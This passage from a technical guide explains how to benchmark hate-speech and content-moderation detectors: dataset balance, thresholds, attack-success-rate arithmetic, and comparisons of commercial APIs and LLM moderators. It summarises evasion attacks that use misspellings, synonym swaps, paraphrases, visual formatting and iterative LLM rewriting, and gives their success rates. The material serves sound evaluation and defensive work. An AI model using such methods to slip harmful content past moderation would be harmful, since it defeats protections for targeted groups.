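|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| OpenAI text-moderation | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
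| LFTW | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| HSBERT | 0.785 | 0.813 | 0.606 | 0.548 |
| Detoxify Original | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.598 | 0.595 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.773 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| Detoxify Unbiased | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.543 |

Every detector did worse on human writing than on HateBenchSet, and OpenAI's detector dropped from second place to fourth. For a buyer who moderates human comments, the last column matters more than the first.

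Perspective's F1 fell from 0.878 on GPT-3.5 text to 0.621 on GPT-4 text, and Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors are less effective on text from newer language models. But the two scores are not directly comparable, because 72% of the GPT-3.5 texts were hateful, compared with 31% of the GPT-4 texts. F1 can change with the share of hateful texts even if a detector's error rates stay the same.

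The published figures allow an estimate of how much the mix of hateful and harmless texts affects F1. Perspective correctly passed 81.5% of the harmless GPT-3.5 texts but only 46.3% of the harmless GPT-4 texts. Together with the F1 scores, this implies that it caught about 94% of the hateful GPT-3.5 texts and 98% of the hateful GPT-4 texts. With its GPT-3.5 error rates and GPT-4's mix, its F1 would have been about 0.84, so the mix explains only about 0.04 of the 0.26 drop in F1.

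Nearly all the rest comes from harmless GPT-4 texts that Perspective flagged. Of GPT-4's harmless texts, 53% contained swearing, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. So the fall in F1 shows that Perspective often mistook friendly swearing for hate, and is not evidence that GPT-4 writes hate that Perspective can't detect.

### Using a language model as annotator

Becker and colleagues had 16,524 outputs from nine models, too many to label entirely by hand, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They checked its labelling by also running it on the original HateBenchSet, where its labels matched the human ones for 86.4% of the texts.

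GPT-5-mini more often called harmless texts hateful (748, or 18% of them) than hateful texts harmless (270, or 7%). Its accuracy also depended on which group a text was about. F1 for the hateful class was 0.959 for texts about Christians and 0.955 for Mormons, but 0.754 for Asian people and 0.761 for Black people. If a tester used these labels to compare how well a detector protects different groups, some of the apparent differences would come from GPT-5-mini's labelling errors. GPT-5-mini disagreed with the human labels most often on OPT's texts (28.9%), where the human annotators had also agreed least.

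GPT-5-mini's yes-or-no judgements of whether a text was hateful had an accuracy of 0.866, the same as Shen and colleagues reported for TweetHate. An annotator that is no more accurate than the best detector can't reliably rank the top detectors.

GPT-5-mini's labels may also favour some detectors. On the original texts with human labels, TweetHate came first in the rerun with an F1 of 0.844, just ahead of OpenAI's omni-moderation at 0.838. On the new texts with GPT-5-mini's labels, omni-moderation came first with 0.891, while TweetHate had 0.824. Becker and colleagues think the likely reason is that OpenAI made both the annotator and the detector.

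Such a bias arises when the annotator and the detector make the same mistakes. Suppose GPT-5-mini wrongly labels 100 harmless texts as hateful, and a detector from the same company flags 80 of them while a rival company's detector flags 20. Measured against human labels, the first detector makes 80 errors and the rival 20, but measured against GPT-5-mini's labels, these counts are reversed.

The rerun does not prove that this happened, because the texts changed along with the labels. A cleaner test would score every detector on the original HateBenchSet twice, once against the human labels and once against GPT-5-mini's. The texts and the detectors' decisions would be identical both times, so only the labels could change the ranking.

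Becker and colleagues also cite research suggesting that labels from language models can preserve the ranking of systems even when they are poor substitutes for human labels. That may hold when the labelling model is unrelated to every system being compared. Testers who can't avoid automatic labels should at least choose a model from a company whose detectors aren't being tested, and have people check a random sample of the labels for each identity group.

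### Why the set needs harmless texts

If a test contained only hateful texts, a detector that flagged everything would have perfect recall, and no attack could get a text past it. A detector that flagged every mention of gay people or Muslims would also resist any attack that left those words unchanged. Only harmless texts about the same groups can reveal this problem, because both detectors would wrongly flag them.

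Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five commercial services on four balanced or nearly balanced datasets, using more than five million queries between March and August 2024. The hate in Civil Comments (long comments) and HateXplain (short posts) is mostly explicit, while SBIC and ToxiGen contain much more implicit hate. The tests predate omni-moderation, and the Microsoft service was Azure Content Moderator, an older product than Azure AI Content Safety. Each cell gives the share of harmless texts flagged, followed by the share of hateful texts missed.

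| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
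| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

Hartmann and colleagues report 70.3% accuracy for OpenAI on ToxiGen, but OpenAI's error rates on that dataset imply about 81%, so at least one of the published figures is wrong.

Google's service missed only 1.8% of the hateful texts in Civil Comments, the lowest miss rate in the table, but it flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones. It would have looked excellent in a test with only hateful texts. On ToxiGen, Perspective flagged almost none of the harmless texts but missed three quarters of the hateful ones.

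A different threshold would have helped Perspective. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. Perspective had an AUC of 82.9% on ToxiGen, so it usually scored hateful texts higher than harmless ones, though most of the hateful texts' scores were below the threshold for flagging.

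The AUC can also be calculated for each group. For the ToxiGen figures below, half the texts in each comparison are about that group and half come from the whole dataset.

| Group | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 80% | 75% | 65% | 86% | 85% |
| Black | 68% | 66% | 66% | 87% | 75% |
| Disabled | 80% | 41% | 68% | 93% | 82% |
| Female | 86% | 76% | 71% | 82% | 90% |
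| Jewish | 77% | 49% | 64% | 86% | 81% |
| Latinx | 71% | 73% | 57% | 86% | 72% |
| LGBTQIA+ | 69% | 57% | 49% | 86% | 73% |
| Muslim | 75% | 50% | 61% | 85% | 86% |

Google's scores were no better than guesses for texts about Jewish, Muslim or disabled people, and changing the threshold would not fix that. Google's API flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

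The researchers tested whether the names of groups were responsible by replacing minority names in sentences with those of the corresponding majority groups and comparing the scores. Most minority names raised the score. The effect was strongest for LGBTQIA+ people, and it appeared in all five services. "Gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average and "LGBTQ+" by only 0.05. OpenAI's service had the smallest differences overall. Sentences naming Latinx people often scored lower than the same sentences with "white".

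Training data probably explains much of this. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences that contained a neutral name for a minority were labelled hateful. A detector trained on posts like these can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of hate and still do well on a test set with the same imbalance. A tester can correct for this by matching each hateful text with a harmless one that names the same group and has a similar amount of swearing.

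### Hate without hateful words

Hartmann and colleagues reread a sample of the hateful texts that the five services missed. Implicit hate, which avoids slurs and threats, was the most common cause of failure for every service, accounting for 19% to 28% of the sampled misses.

Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) built *SoftHateBench* to test for an especially indirect kind of hate speech, in which a text leads the reader to a hostile conclusion without stating it. They used a language model to extract the hostile claim from each of a set of hateful posts in existing datasets. Their software then worked backwards from the claim to two statements, one expressing a widely shared value, such as public safety, and one connecting the group to a threat to that value. The finished text contains only those two statements. The benchmark has 4,745 of these "soft" texts, each in two further versions. One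 refers to the group indirectly, and the other also turns the argument into a social media post with its hostility disguised.

On average, twelve detectors and language models caught 76.8% of the original hateful posts, 43.5% of the basic soft versions, 32.9% of those with an indirect group reference and 21.2% of the disguised posts. Llama Guard, a guard model, fell from 71.2% to 0.6%, and GPT-5-mini, which caught the most disguised posts, fell from 91.6% to 49.8%. Su and colleagues did not test any moderation APIs.

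The fall in detection is real, but the figures exaggerate it. Three annotators checked 500 sets of texts and accepted 85% of the basic soft versions as valid examples of soft hate, 76% of those with an indirect group reference and 64% of the disguised posts. A detector that agreed with the annotators on every text would therefore be right not to flag about a third of the disguised posts, but the test would count these as misses. The main test also has no harmless texts, so a detector could score highly partly by flagging too much.

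Missing a soft text may not be an error. Su and colleagues designed these texts to stay within platform rules, and a vendor could reasonably reply that its product enforces those rules. A tester who includes implicit hate should check each text against the vendor's published definition and report the results separately from those for explicit hate. Few implicit texts will be usable in the attack test, because detectors miss so many of them unaltered.

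### Languages other than English

HateBenchSet, SoftHateBench and the texts in *Lost in Moderation* are entirely or almost entirely in English. In *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) adapted HateCheck for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Language models drafted translations of 655 templates, and native speakers corrected or replaced them. Local experts chose the groups to name for each country. For the Philippines and Vietnam, for example, they added people living with HIV. Three native speakers then labelled each of 16,415 test cases, and the researchers kept only those that all three labelled the same way and none marked as unnatural or dependent on context.

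A language model also wrote new cases in more colloquial language. These were longer and more varied, but annotators judged that only 47% of the sampled Indonesian cases and 70% of the Thai ones matched the functional test they were written for. This makes generated cases a poor replacement for templates when the aim is to find exactly where a detector fails.

Twelve language models were tested without further training. OpenAI's o3 was the best in every language, with an F1 of 89.0 out of 100 in Indonesian, 87.6 in Vietnamese, 82.6 in Tagalog and 80.2 in Thai. The weaker models' scores varied more between languages. Pangea, a multilingual model whose original training did not include Tagalog, scored 73.9 in Vietnamese and 53.8 in Tagalog. The models classified threats and slurs well and did worst on harmless texts that quote hate to condemn it. They also often flagged sentences that negate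 a hateful statement.

Ng and colleagues left out sentences that mix two languages, although they say people in the region often mix languages to evade detection. They also didn't test any commercial moderation APIs. A publisher in Manila would therefore have to run the Tagalog cases through each API it was considering, and add its own texts that mix Tagalog and English.

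## Setting thresholds and counting successful attacks

Before attacking anything, the tester sends every labelled text to each detector unaltered. The hateful texts that a detector flags at this stage are its eligible samples. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of them that the detector no longer flags once the attack has altered them:

ASR = eligible samples not flagged after the attack ÷ eligible samples

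The attack success rate (ASR) depends on whether it includes texts that the model had already misclassified. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page in the documentation of TextAttack, a software library for attacking text classifiers, gives an example. A model misclassified 43 of 200 texts before any attack, so the software attacked only the other 157. It succeeded on 128 of them, an ASR of 81.5%. Counting the 43 original mistakes as successes would have raised the ASR to 85.5% of all 200 texts, even though the software never attacked those 43.

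The ASR doesn't measure how much hate the detector catches before the attack, so a tester should also report recall after the attack, the share of all hateful texts that the detector still flags. If the texts it missed before the attack stay missed, this equals clean recall × (1 − ASR). A detector with a clean recall of 0.90 and an ASR of 50% has a recall of 0.45 after the attack, and one with a clean recall of 0.40 and an ASR of 20% has a recall of 0.32. The first detector still catches more hateful texts, despite its worse ASR.

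### How the threshold changes the result

In this invented example, two detectors score the same 100 hateful texts. Both give every text 0.95 before the attack.

| | Detector C | Detector D |
|---|---|---|
| Texts scoring 0.10 after the attack | 0 | 40 |
| Texts scoring 0.30 | 10 | 0 |
| Texts scoring 0.65 | 70 | 0 |
| Texts scoring 0.90 | 20 | 60 |
| ASR with a threshold of 0.5 | 10% | 40% |
| ASR with a threshold of 0.8 | 80% | 40% |

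The attack lowers most of C's scores moderately and some of D's scores drastically. C looks four times as robust as D with a threshold of 0.5 but only half as robust with a threshold of 0.8, even though the scores are the same in both cases.

The threshold also determines which texts are eligible, which can move the ASR in the opposite direction. Suppose a detector gives 50 hateful texts a clean score of 0.55 and another 50 a clean score of 0.95, and an attack lowers these scores to 0.30 and 0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, all 100 texts are eligible and half escape, so the ASR is 50%. With a threshold of 0.8, only the 50 high-scoring texts are eligible and none escape, so the ASR is 0%. The detector flags the same 50 altered texts in both cases, and the ASR falls only because the higher threshold makes the detector miss the other 50 texts even before the attack.

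Testers cannot always calculate the ASR at a new threshold from saved scores. Most of the attacks in HateBench change words until the detector's decision changes, then stop. If an attack on a detector with a threshold of 0.5 stops when a text scores 0.45, that text would still be flagged at a threshold of 0.4, although one more change might have got it through. Saved scores therefore understate the ASR at lower thresholds, so the tester has to run the attack again.

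### Three ways to set the threshold

#### The vendor's default

The simplest option is to test each service at the vendor's default settings. This is the right choice for a publisher that will never change those settings, because it measures the performance that publisher will get. It is a poor basis for comparing products, because vendors choose very different balances between missing hate speech and wrongly flagging other content.

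*Digital Guardians* (Weber, Huber and colleagues, 2025) tested Perspective and OpenAI's older moderation model on 1,592 reader comments from German newspapers, 329 of which annotators had labelled as hate speech. Perspective returns scores but no built-in flag, and its documentation recommended a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9 for research. The researchers tried 0.38, 0.5 and 0.8, and counted a comment as flagged if any of its Perspective scores exceeded the threshold. For OpenAI's model, they used the overall flag. The counts below for Perspective's two lower thresholds are calculated from the published recall and accuracy.

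| Detector | Hateful comments flagged (of 329) | Acceptable comments flagged (of 1,263) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.38 | 154 (47%) | 187 (15%) |
| Perspective, threshold 0.5 | 91 (28%) | 65 (5%) |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 6 (2%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| OpenAI, default flag | 231 (70%) | 384 (30%) |

At a threshold of 0.8, well inside the recommended range, Perspective would have only six samples eligible for an attack, and each one that evaded detection would raise its attack success rate by 17 percentage points. Labelling errors do not explain the low recall. The researchers later had annotators recheck the comments where GPT-4o disagreed with the original labels, and changed 201 labels, but Perspective's recall at 0.8 stayed below 2%.

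Using a combined measure that gives extra weight to recall, Weber and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's service performed better overall. But at its default threshold, OpenAI's service flagged twice as many acceptable comments as Perspective did at 0.38, the lowest threshold they tried. The two were almost level on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes into account true and false positives and negatives: OpenAI scored 0.33, and Perspective scored 0.32 at the 0.38 threshold. Much of the difference in recall may therefore come from where the thresholds were set, and testing Perspective at a still lower threshold would have shown how much.

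#### The best F1 score

A second option is to set aside some labelled texts, find the threshold that gives each detector its highest F1 on them, and use that threshold for the rest of the test. This shows each detector at its best on a particular kind of text and makes results easier to compare with research that used the same method.

In their rerun of HateBench, Becker and colleagues plotted the detectors' F1 scores against the threshold. For TweetHate, LFTW and both versions of Detoxify, F1 hardly changed over a wide range of thresholds. The threshold mattered more for Perspective and omni-moderation, whose curves were closer to a bell shape. HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain did well only within a narrow range of low thresholds, and their F1 dropped sharply outside it.

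If F1 on clean text stays flat across a range of thresholds, few clean texts have scores in that range. The choice of threshold can still matter in an attack test, because an attack can push many hateful texts into that range. Thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 could then give the same F1 on clean text but very different attack success rates (ASRs).

The best threshold also depends on how common hate is. Suppose a low threshold gives recall of 0.90 and flags 20% of harmless texts, while a high one gives recall of 0.70 and flags 2%. If half the texts are hateful, the low threshold has the better F1 for the hateful class, at 0.86 against 0.81. If only 1% are hateful, the high threshold is better, at 0.38 against 0.08. HateBenchSet is 46% hateful, so thresholds fitted to it are probably too low for an ordinary comment section.

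Becker and colleagues seem to have chosen their thresholds on the same texts they used to report F1, which would make the scores slightly too high. The thresholds may also have worked badly on other texts. On human-written comments, most detectors scored at least 0.1 lower on F1 than in the original study. They also found that most detectors wrongly flagged many harmless texts about gay people. This problem disappeared when they used the original study's results, and they blamed their thresholds. The size of the problem is unclear, because they report that Perspective flagged 595 texts about gay people, but HateBenchSet cannot contain more than 324 about any one group.

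#### An equal false-positive rate

The third option is to give every detector the same false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless texts it flags. The tester runs each detector on a separate set of harmless texts and sets its threshold at the score that only, say, 5% of the texts exceed.

This is the best method for comparing robustness, because otherwise a detector can look robust just by flagging too much. Suppose Detector C from the example above gives 20% of harmless texts a score over 0.5, and 5% a score over 0.8. Detector D gives only 5% a score over 0.5. At a false-positive rate of 5%, C's threshold is 0.8 and D's is 0.5, so their ASRs are 80% and 40%. When both thresholds were 0.5, C had the lower ASR but wrongly flagged four times as many harmless texts.

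The harmless texts should resemble what the buyer's users write, and there should be enough of them to measure the false-positive rate precisely. A measured false-positive rate of 5% has a margin of error of about three percentage points with 200 texts and about 1.4 points with 1,000. Sometimes the detectors' false-positive rates can't be matched exactly, because Azure's severity ratings have only eight levels, so its threshold moves in large steps, and some detectors return a verdict without a score. In that case, the tester can measure the false-positive rate of the least adjustable detector and set the others to match it.

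A buyer should compare products mainly at equal false-positive rates, with a second set of results at the settings they plan to use. The tester should fix all thresholds before running any attack, because someone who has seen the attacked scores could choose thresholds that favour one product.

### Which texts to count

When a study compares several detectors, the eligible samples can be either the hateful texts that every detector flags or, for each detector, all the hateful texts it flags.

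With a shared set, every detector is tested on the same texts, so a difference in ASR cannot come from one detector getting easier texts. The drawback is that the least sensitive detector determines the set's contents. If a panel included a filter like Twitch's AutoMod, which caught 22% of hateful messages in the study by Shukla and colleagues, the other detectors would lose most of their eligible samples, and the remaining texts would probably be the most blatant ones.

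Separate sets use more of the data and are more relevant to a customer of a single product, but they can penalise a detector for catching difficult texts. Suppose Detector E flags 60 obvious hateful texts and an attack gets 30 of them through, for an ASR of 50%. Detector F flags the same 60 and also 30 borderline texts that E misses. The attack gets 30 of the obvious texts and 27 of the borderline ones past F, for an ASR of 63%. F looks less robust, although it does as well as E on the 60 texts they both flagged and still flags more altered texts overall (33, compared with 30 for E).

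#### Three image services with separate sets

Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, used separate sets to test three commercial image-moderation services: OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. They sent about 600,000 queries in total. They compared the services on 1,000 pornographic images, because all three cover pornography.

The researchers turned three kinds of output into a yes-or-no decision. OpenAI's service already returns a flag. The researchers counted an image as flagged by Amazon if the service returned any moderation label, and by Google if it rated at least one relevant category "likely" or "very likely". These rules act as thresholds, and the researchers did not adjust them to give the services equal false-positive rates.

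The researchers applied seven simple changes to the images. Four of these, such as blurring, have an adjustable strength, and a strong enough version would count as a success only because it destroyed the image. To prevent this, they set a floor on structural similarity, a measure that is 1 for identical images and falls as the altered image loses the structure of the original. For each image, they used the strongest tested version that stayed at or above the floor, and they repeated the analysis with several floors. This may miss some successes, since a service could flag the strongest permitted version of an image but not a weaker one.

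Colour inversion, which turns an image into its negative, has no adjustable strength, so the floor did not apply to it. It gave these results:

| | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images flagged when clean | 962 | 985 | 912 |
| ASR for colour inversion | 44.0% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Images that escaped | 423 | 62 | 74 |
| Images missed in total, clean misses included | 461 | 77 | 162 |

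The last two rows are calculated from the published rates, and the last one is based on the assumption that a service would also miss the inverted versions of any clean images it missed.

Amazon's weakness does not depend on the choice of denominator. At most 141 of the clean images got past one or more services, so all three services flagged at least 859 of the same images. Even with the least favourable overlap, Amazon's ASR on these shared images would be at least 37%, and the other two services' ASRs would be at most 9%.

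The comparison between Google and OpenAI is much less certain. Their ASRs are only 1.8 percentage points apart, and the order could reverse on a shared set of images. For a platform, though, the gap is wider, because the ASRs exclude images the services missed before any alteration. OpenAI's service missed 88 and Google's missed 15. With these included, OpenAI's service let through about twice as many images as Google's.

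Alecci and colleagues also ignored the datasets' own labels and made any image eligible if a service flagged it. This matters little for a set of pornographic images, but it matters for the Hateful Memes dataset, which they used in a further test of OpenAI's service. The service flagged 1,337 of the 11,605 memes, but none for hate, because it checks for hate only in text. Some of the flagged memes may not have been hateful. A test of hate speech detection should use only items that people have labelled as hateful and that the service has flagged in the relevant category.

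#### Texts that change sides without an attack

Some texts cross the threshold when they are sent again, even if nobody has altered them. Weber and colleagues sent the same comments to OpenAI's service three times, and it flagged 615, 613 and 615 of them. The changes are small, but an attack that queries a detector hundreds of times gives a borderline text many chances to go unflagged. A tester can send each clean text twice, use only those flagged both times, and send each successful altered text again to confirm that it still goes unflagged.

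Failed requests can also look like escapes. When Weber and colleagues did not specify a language, Perspective returned errors for some comments in German dialect, and these comments were classified as not hateful. The errors stopped when they set the language to German. Heavy misspelling might also confuse automatic language detection, so testers should set the language and exclude any text that produces an error.

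### The mismatch in HateBench's sample

In HateBench, Shen and colleagues tested their attacks on a shared set of 120 texts. The paper does not give their thresholds, but Becker and colleagues recovered them from the study's code. The threshold was 0.5 for TweetHate and 0.356 for Perspective. For OpenAI's text-moderation, Shen and colleagues used two thresholds. A text needed a score of only 0.055 to enter the sample, but an attack counted as successful if the text then scored below a higher threshold, apparently 0.37. Six of the 120 texts already scored below the higher threshold, so they were unflagged before any attack.

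Becker and colleagues argue that this probably made the attacks look more successful than they were. When they drew 120 fresh texts from HateBenchSet, using the same thresholds to select texts and to judge attacks, the ASR was 0.062 lower on average. They write that borderline texts making up about 5% of the original sample are enough to explain this drop, though they add that chance differences between small samples may have contributed.

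The arithmetic does not support the first explanation. If *a* is the ASR on the 114 eligible texts, counting the other six as automatic successes would give a reported ASR of (114*a* + 6) ÷ 120, which is 0.05 × (1 − *a*) higher than *a*. The increase could reach 0.05 only if the attack failed on every other text. The published ASRs against text-moderation ranged from 0.728 to 0.974, so the six texts could have added between about 0.001 and 0.014.

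The six texts that the model got wrong at the start may not have added to the attack success rate (ASR). One published ASR, 0.728, is impossible with 120 texts, because 87 successes would give 0.725 and 88 would give 0.733, but 83 successes out of 114 give 0.728. Four of the five main ASRs published for text-moderation do not fit a whole number of successes out of 120, while all five fit one out of 114, allowing for a small rounding difference. The software that Shen and colleagues published with the study loads TextAttack, which skips texts that the model gets wrong at the start, so it probably skipped the six texts and left them out of the denominator. This is an inference from the published figures, because the paper does not say how the researchers handled these texts. If it is right, the threshold mismatch did not bias the ASR, since the remaining 114 texts all met the higher threshold.

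The fall also affected detectors that had no mismatch. These averages, calculated from Becker and colleagues' results for six attacks, compare their own runs on the two samples:

| Detector | Mean ASR, original texts | Mean ASR, fresh texts | Fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 87.4% | 79.6% | 7.8 |
| TweetHate | 86.7% | 82.1% | 4.6 |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 84.7% | 82.8% | 1.9 |

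Becker and colleagues give 0.062 as the average fall for OpenAI's detector and TweetHate, but it matches the average for Perspective and TweetHate. Those two detectors each used the same threshold to select texts and to judge attacks. Only OpenAI's detector used different thresholds for the two steps, and it had the smallest fall.

A difference in the kinds of text could explain part of the fall. The two longer prompts that told the language models to swear produced 83% of the original 120 texts, but 95% of the pool from which Shen and colleagues should have drawn them at random. Texts from the plainer prompts may be easier to disguise. But even if all of those texts had evaded detection, this difference would explain only about a third of Perspective's fall and half of TweetHate's, assuming 95% of the fresh texts came from the longer prompts. The researchers could test this by reporting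 the ASR separately for each type of prompt.

Chance is a plausible explanation for the rest. Becker and colleagues calculated a p-value of 0.0012 for the fall, which would normally make chance very unlikely, but their test treated 12 combinations of detector and attack as independent when all 12 used the same two sets of 120 texts. If the original sample happened to contain a few more easily disguised texts, most of the 12 ASRs would be higher together.

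At an ASR of 85%, a sample of 120 texts has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Reducing it to three points would take about 540 eligible texts. A tester should therefore estimate each detector's clean recall in a small pilot first, because if a detector catches only half of the hateful texts, the tester would need to start with nearly 1,100.

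## Choosing attacks and giving every system a fair test

After fixing the thresholds and collecting enough eligible texts, the tester has to decide how to alter the texts. Alsmadi and colleagues sort attacks by whether they change characters, words, sentences or a mixture of these. Another family of attacks, absent from HateBench, changes how a text looks on the page.

### What each kind of change does to a text

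A character-level attack misspells a few important words but leaves the grammar and word order intact, and readers can usually work out the original words. The misspellings make the text harder to read, and sometimes one accidentally produces a different real word. Shen and colleagues used a language model to score how natural the altered texts were, with higher scores meaning less natural writing. Texts from DeepWordBug, a character-level attack, averaged 175 to 214 depending on the detector, compared with 83 to 109 for TextFooler, which swaps whole words.

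Many people misspell words online on purpose. *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023) describes habits such as repeating or dropping letters, replacing them with symbols and changing their case. People do this for emphasis, as a joke or to get past filters, so altered spelling alone isn't evidence of bad intent.

Word-level attacks replace words with near-synonyms. The spelling and sentence structure stay intact, but the tone can shift. These attacks often replace the name of the targeted group, because that word tends to have a large effect on the score. The closest human equivalent is euphemism or coded language, but the resemblance is loose because the software picks from general lists of similar words, while people use terms that their own community will understand.

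A sentence-level attack rewrites the whole text, as someone might reword a post after a site removed it. The result is usually fluent but can lose the original meaning. In HateBench, the paraphrases averaged 0.54 to 0.59 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where identical texts score 1, while the texts from the other four attacks averaged 0.79 to 0.92.

Changes to visual presentation use layout and emphasis to guide the reader's eye. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) placed short harmful sentences inside favourable customer reviews and formatted them so that readers would pick them out. The harmful words can keep their spelling, but the text becomes much longer and doesn't read normally from start to finish. The researchers based their changes on features that five large platforms offer. Social network users format text for emphasis, but hiding one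 message inside another is much less common.

Tests of this family need a control in which the harmful words are mixed into harmless text without visual emphasis. That alone got about 70% of texts past Perspective, and the most effective formatting raised the figure to 99%. Reporting only the 99% would credit the formatting with an effect that came largely from the added harmless text. Testers should also record the exact characters sent. A text API does not receive colour or highlighting, so these can affect a score only if the formatting codes are part of the text, and a platform might remove the codes before it calls the API.

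### The standard attacks and their cost

Most comparative tests use a few published attacks that anyone can run with free software. The table gives the averages that Shen and colleagues reported for the five attacks they used. The OpenAI column refers to the retired text-moderation model.

| Attack | Level | Share of words changed | Queries per text: Perspective | OpenAI | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
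| DeepWordBug | Characters | About 13% | 126 | 100 | 82 |
| TextBugger | Characters and words | 18–24% | 194 | 137 | 131 |
| PWWS | Words | 10–12% | 504 | 456 | 457 |
| TextFooler | Words | 11–12% | 329 | 222 | 207 |
| Paraphrase | Whole text | Not reported | 19 | 11 | 17 |

The name of an attack does not fully define it. TextFooler got 96.6% of texts past Perspective in HateBench, but only 32.8% in a test by Yang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues label the attack "TextFooler (Homoglyph)", which suggests that it substituted look-alike characters instead of similar words. Their texts also had at most ten words, which gives an attack less text to change. Their threshold for Perspective was 0.5, compared with 0.356 in HateBench, which should have made evasion easier, so the other differences must have outweighed it. Studies should therefore report the software version, the changes the attack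 was allowed to make and any limit on queries.

### Identical texts or separate searches

Studies that report running "the same attack" on every detector may have used different designs. In one, the tester alters the texts once and sends identical copies to every system. In the other, the tester runs the same search for alterations separately against each system, so each system receives different texts.

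Testing every detector on identical texts shows how each handles a particular set of altered posts, such as posts that people are already copying from one another. This takes one query per text, and any difference in the results must come from the detectors. To measure how hard each detector is to evade for someone who can adapt to it, testers can run a separate search against each one. This requires far more queries, but it doesn't depend on one detector's weaknesses being typical of the others.

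The comparison is distorted when a tester tunes texts against one system and then sends them to the rest. Data from *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) show how large the distortion can be. The researchers collected 5,002 Chinese posts that had got past platforms' moderation until users reported them. The posts contained abuse, pornography, spam, gambling or fraud, and advertising. A language model rewrote them over twelve rounds, revising its approach after each round according to how the moderator had responded. The moderators were general-purpose language models with a written policy, not moderation APIs. A rewrite counted as a success if it passed the moderator and another language model judged its harmful intent still recognisable.

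For each of three moderators, the researchers then took 1,000 of the final rewrites tuned against it and sent them to the other two. Each cell shows the share that succeeded.

| Texts tuned against | Sent to GPT-5.5 | Sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sent to Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.6% | 50.3% | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.7% | 72.3% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.8% | 52.5% | 75.0% |

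A tester who saw only the top row would conclude that GPT-5.5 was the weakest moderator by more than 20 percentage points. A tester who saw only the middle row would conclude that Claude was weakest by 19 points. In each case, the texts had been tuned against the moderator that looks weakest. In separate searches on the full set of posts, the three were almost level, at 73.0% to 73.2%.

This happens because a search keeps the changes that work on its target and discards the rest. Some of those changes exploit weaknesses that all the systems share, but others exploit quirks of the target or rely on texts that happened to score just above its threshold. Systems without those quirks then look stronger than they are. The same applies to texts tuned on a copy of a detector. Shen and colleagues tuned texts on a local imitation, and these evaded the real detectors 21 to 50% of the time.

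Old examples also become less effective, as Gröndahl and colleagues found when they retested the 2017 alterations. In 2022, Ye and colleagues resubmitted four altered sentences from earlier papers to Perspective, and the scores had risen from between 0.07 and 0.27 to between 0.55 and 0.88. Reusing published examples would therefore probably make Perspective look more robust than searching for new ones would.

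A tester can compare detectors fairly on identical texts by altering the texts without consulting any detector in the panel. The tester can also tune texts against each detector in turn and ignore each detector's result on the texts tuned against it. In the table above, this leaves two results for each detector. Gemini's miss rate was 5 points higher than Claude's on the texts tuned against GPT-5.5, and 4 points higher than GPT-5.5's on those tuned against Claude. These differences are small, given a margin of error of about three points on each figure, but they are much closer to the truth than a gap of 20 points.

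Separate searches are fair only if everything except the detector stays the same, including the starting texts, the permitted changes, the query limit and any language model that writes the altered texts. Jian and colleagues showed the effect of that model by changing it while keeping Gemini as the moderator. The attack success rate was 73.0% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 39.9% with Qwen3-32B and 12.3% with GPT-5.5, which refused, toned down the text or answered with a warning in 79% of cases. A model that refuses more often when a text is about certain groups could also make a detector appear to protect those groups better. The tester should log refusals for each group and not count them as texts the detector caught.

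### How many tries to allow

The query budget is the maximum number of times an attack may query the detector for each text. The HateBench table instead reports the average number of queries the attacks used, which can differ between detectors even when success rates are similar. TextFooler succeeded about equally often against all three detectors, but it needed about 60% more queries for Perspective than for TweetHate.

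Paraphrasing needed only 19, 11 and 17 queries. Becker and colleagues found a similar average of 16 when they reran the attack. A patient person could try that many paraphrases without any software, although fewer than half of the paraphrases in HateBench were still equally hateful. Restricting what an attack may change also affects how many queries it needs. TextFooler needed about a third more when Becker and colleagues barred it from altering words that name a group.

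A single success rate with no limit on queries therefore describes only an attacker with unlimited patience. It is more informative to report the ASR at several fixed budgets:

ASR at budget *b* = eligible samples that escape within *b* queries ÷ eligible samples

In this invented example, the same attack runs separately against two detectors, each with 100 eligible samples.

| Queries allowed per text | ASR, Detector G | ASR, Detector H |
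|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
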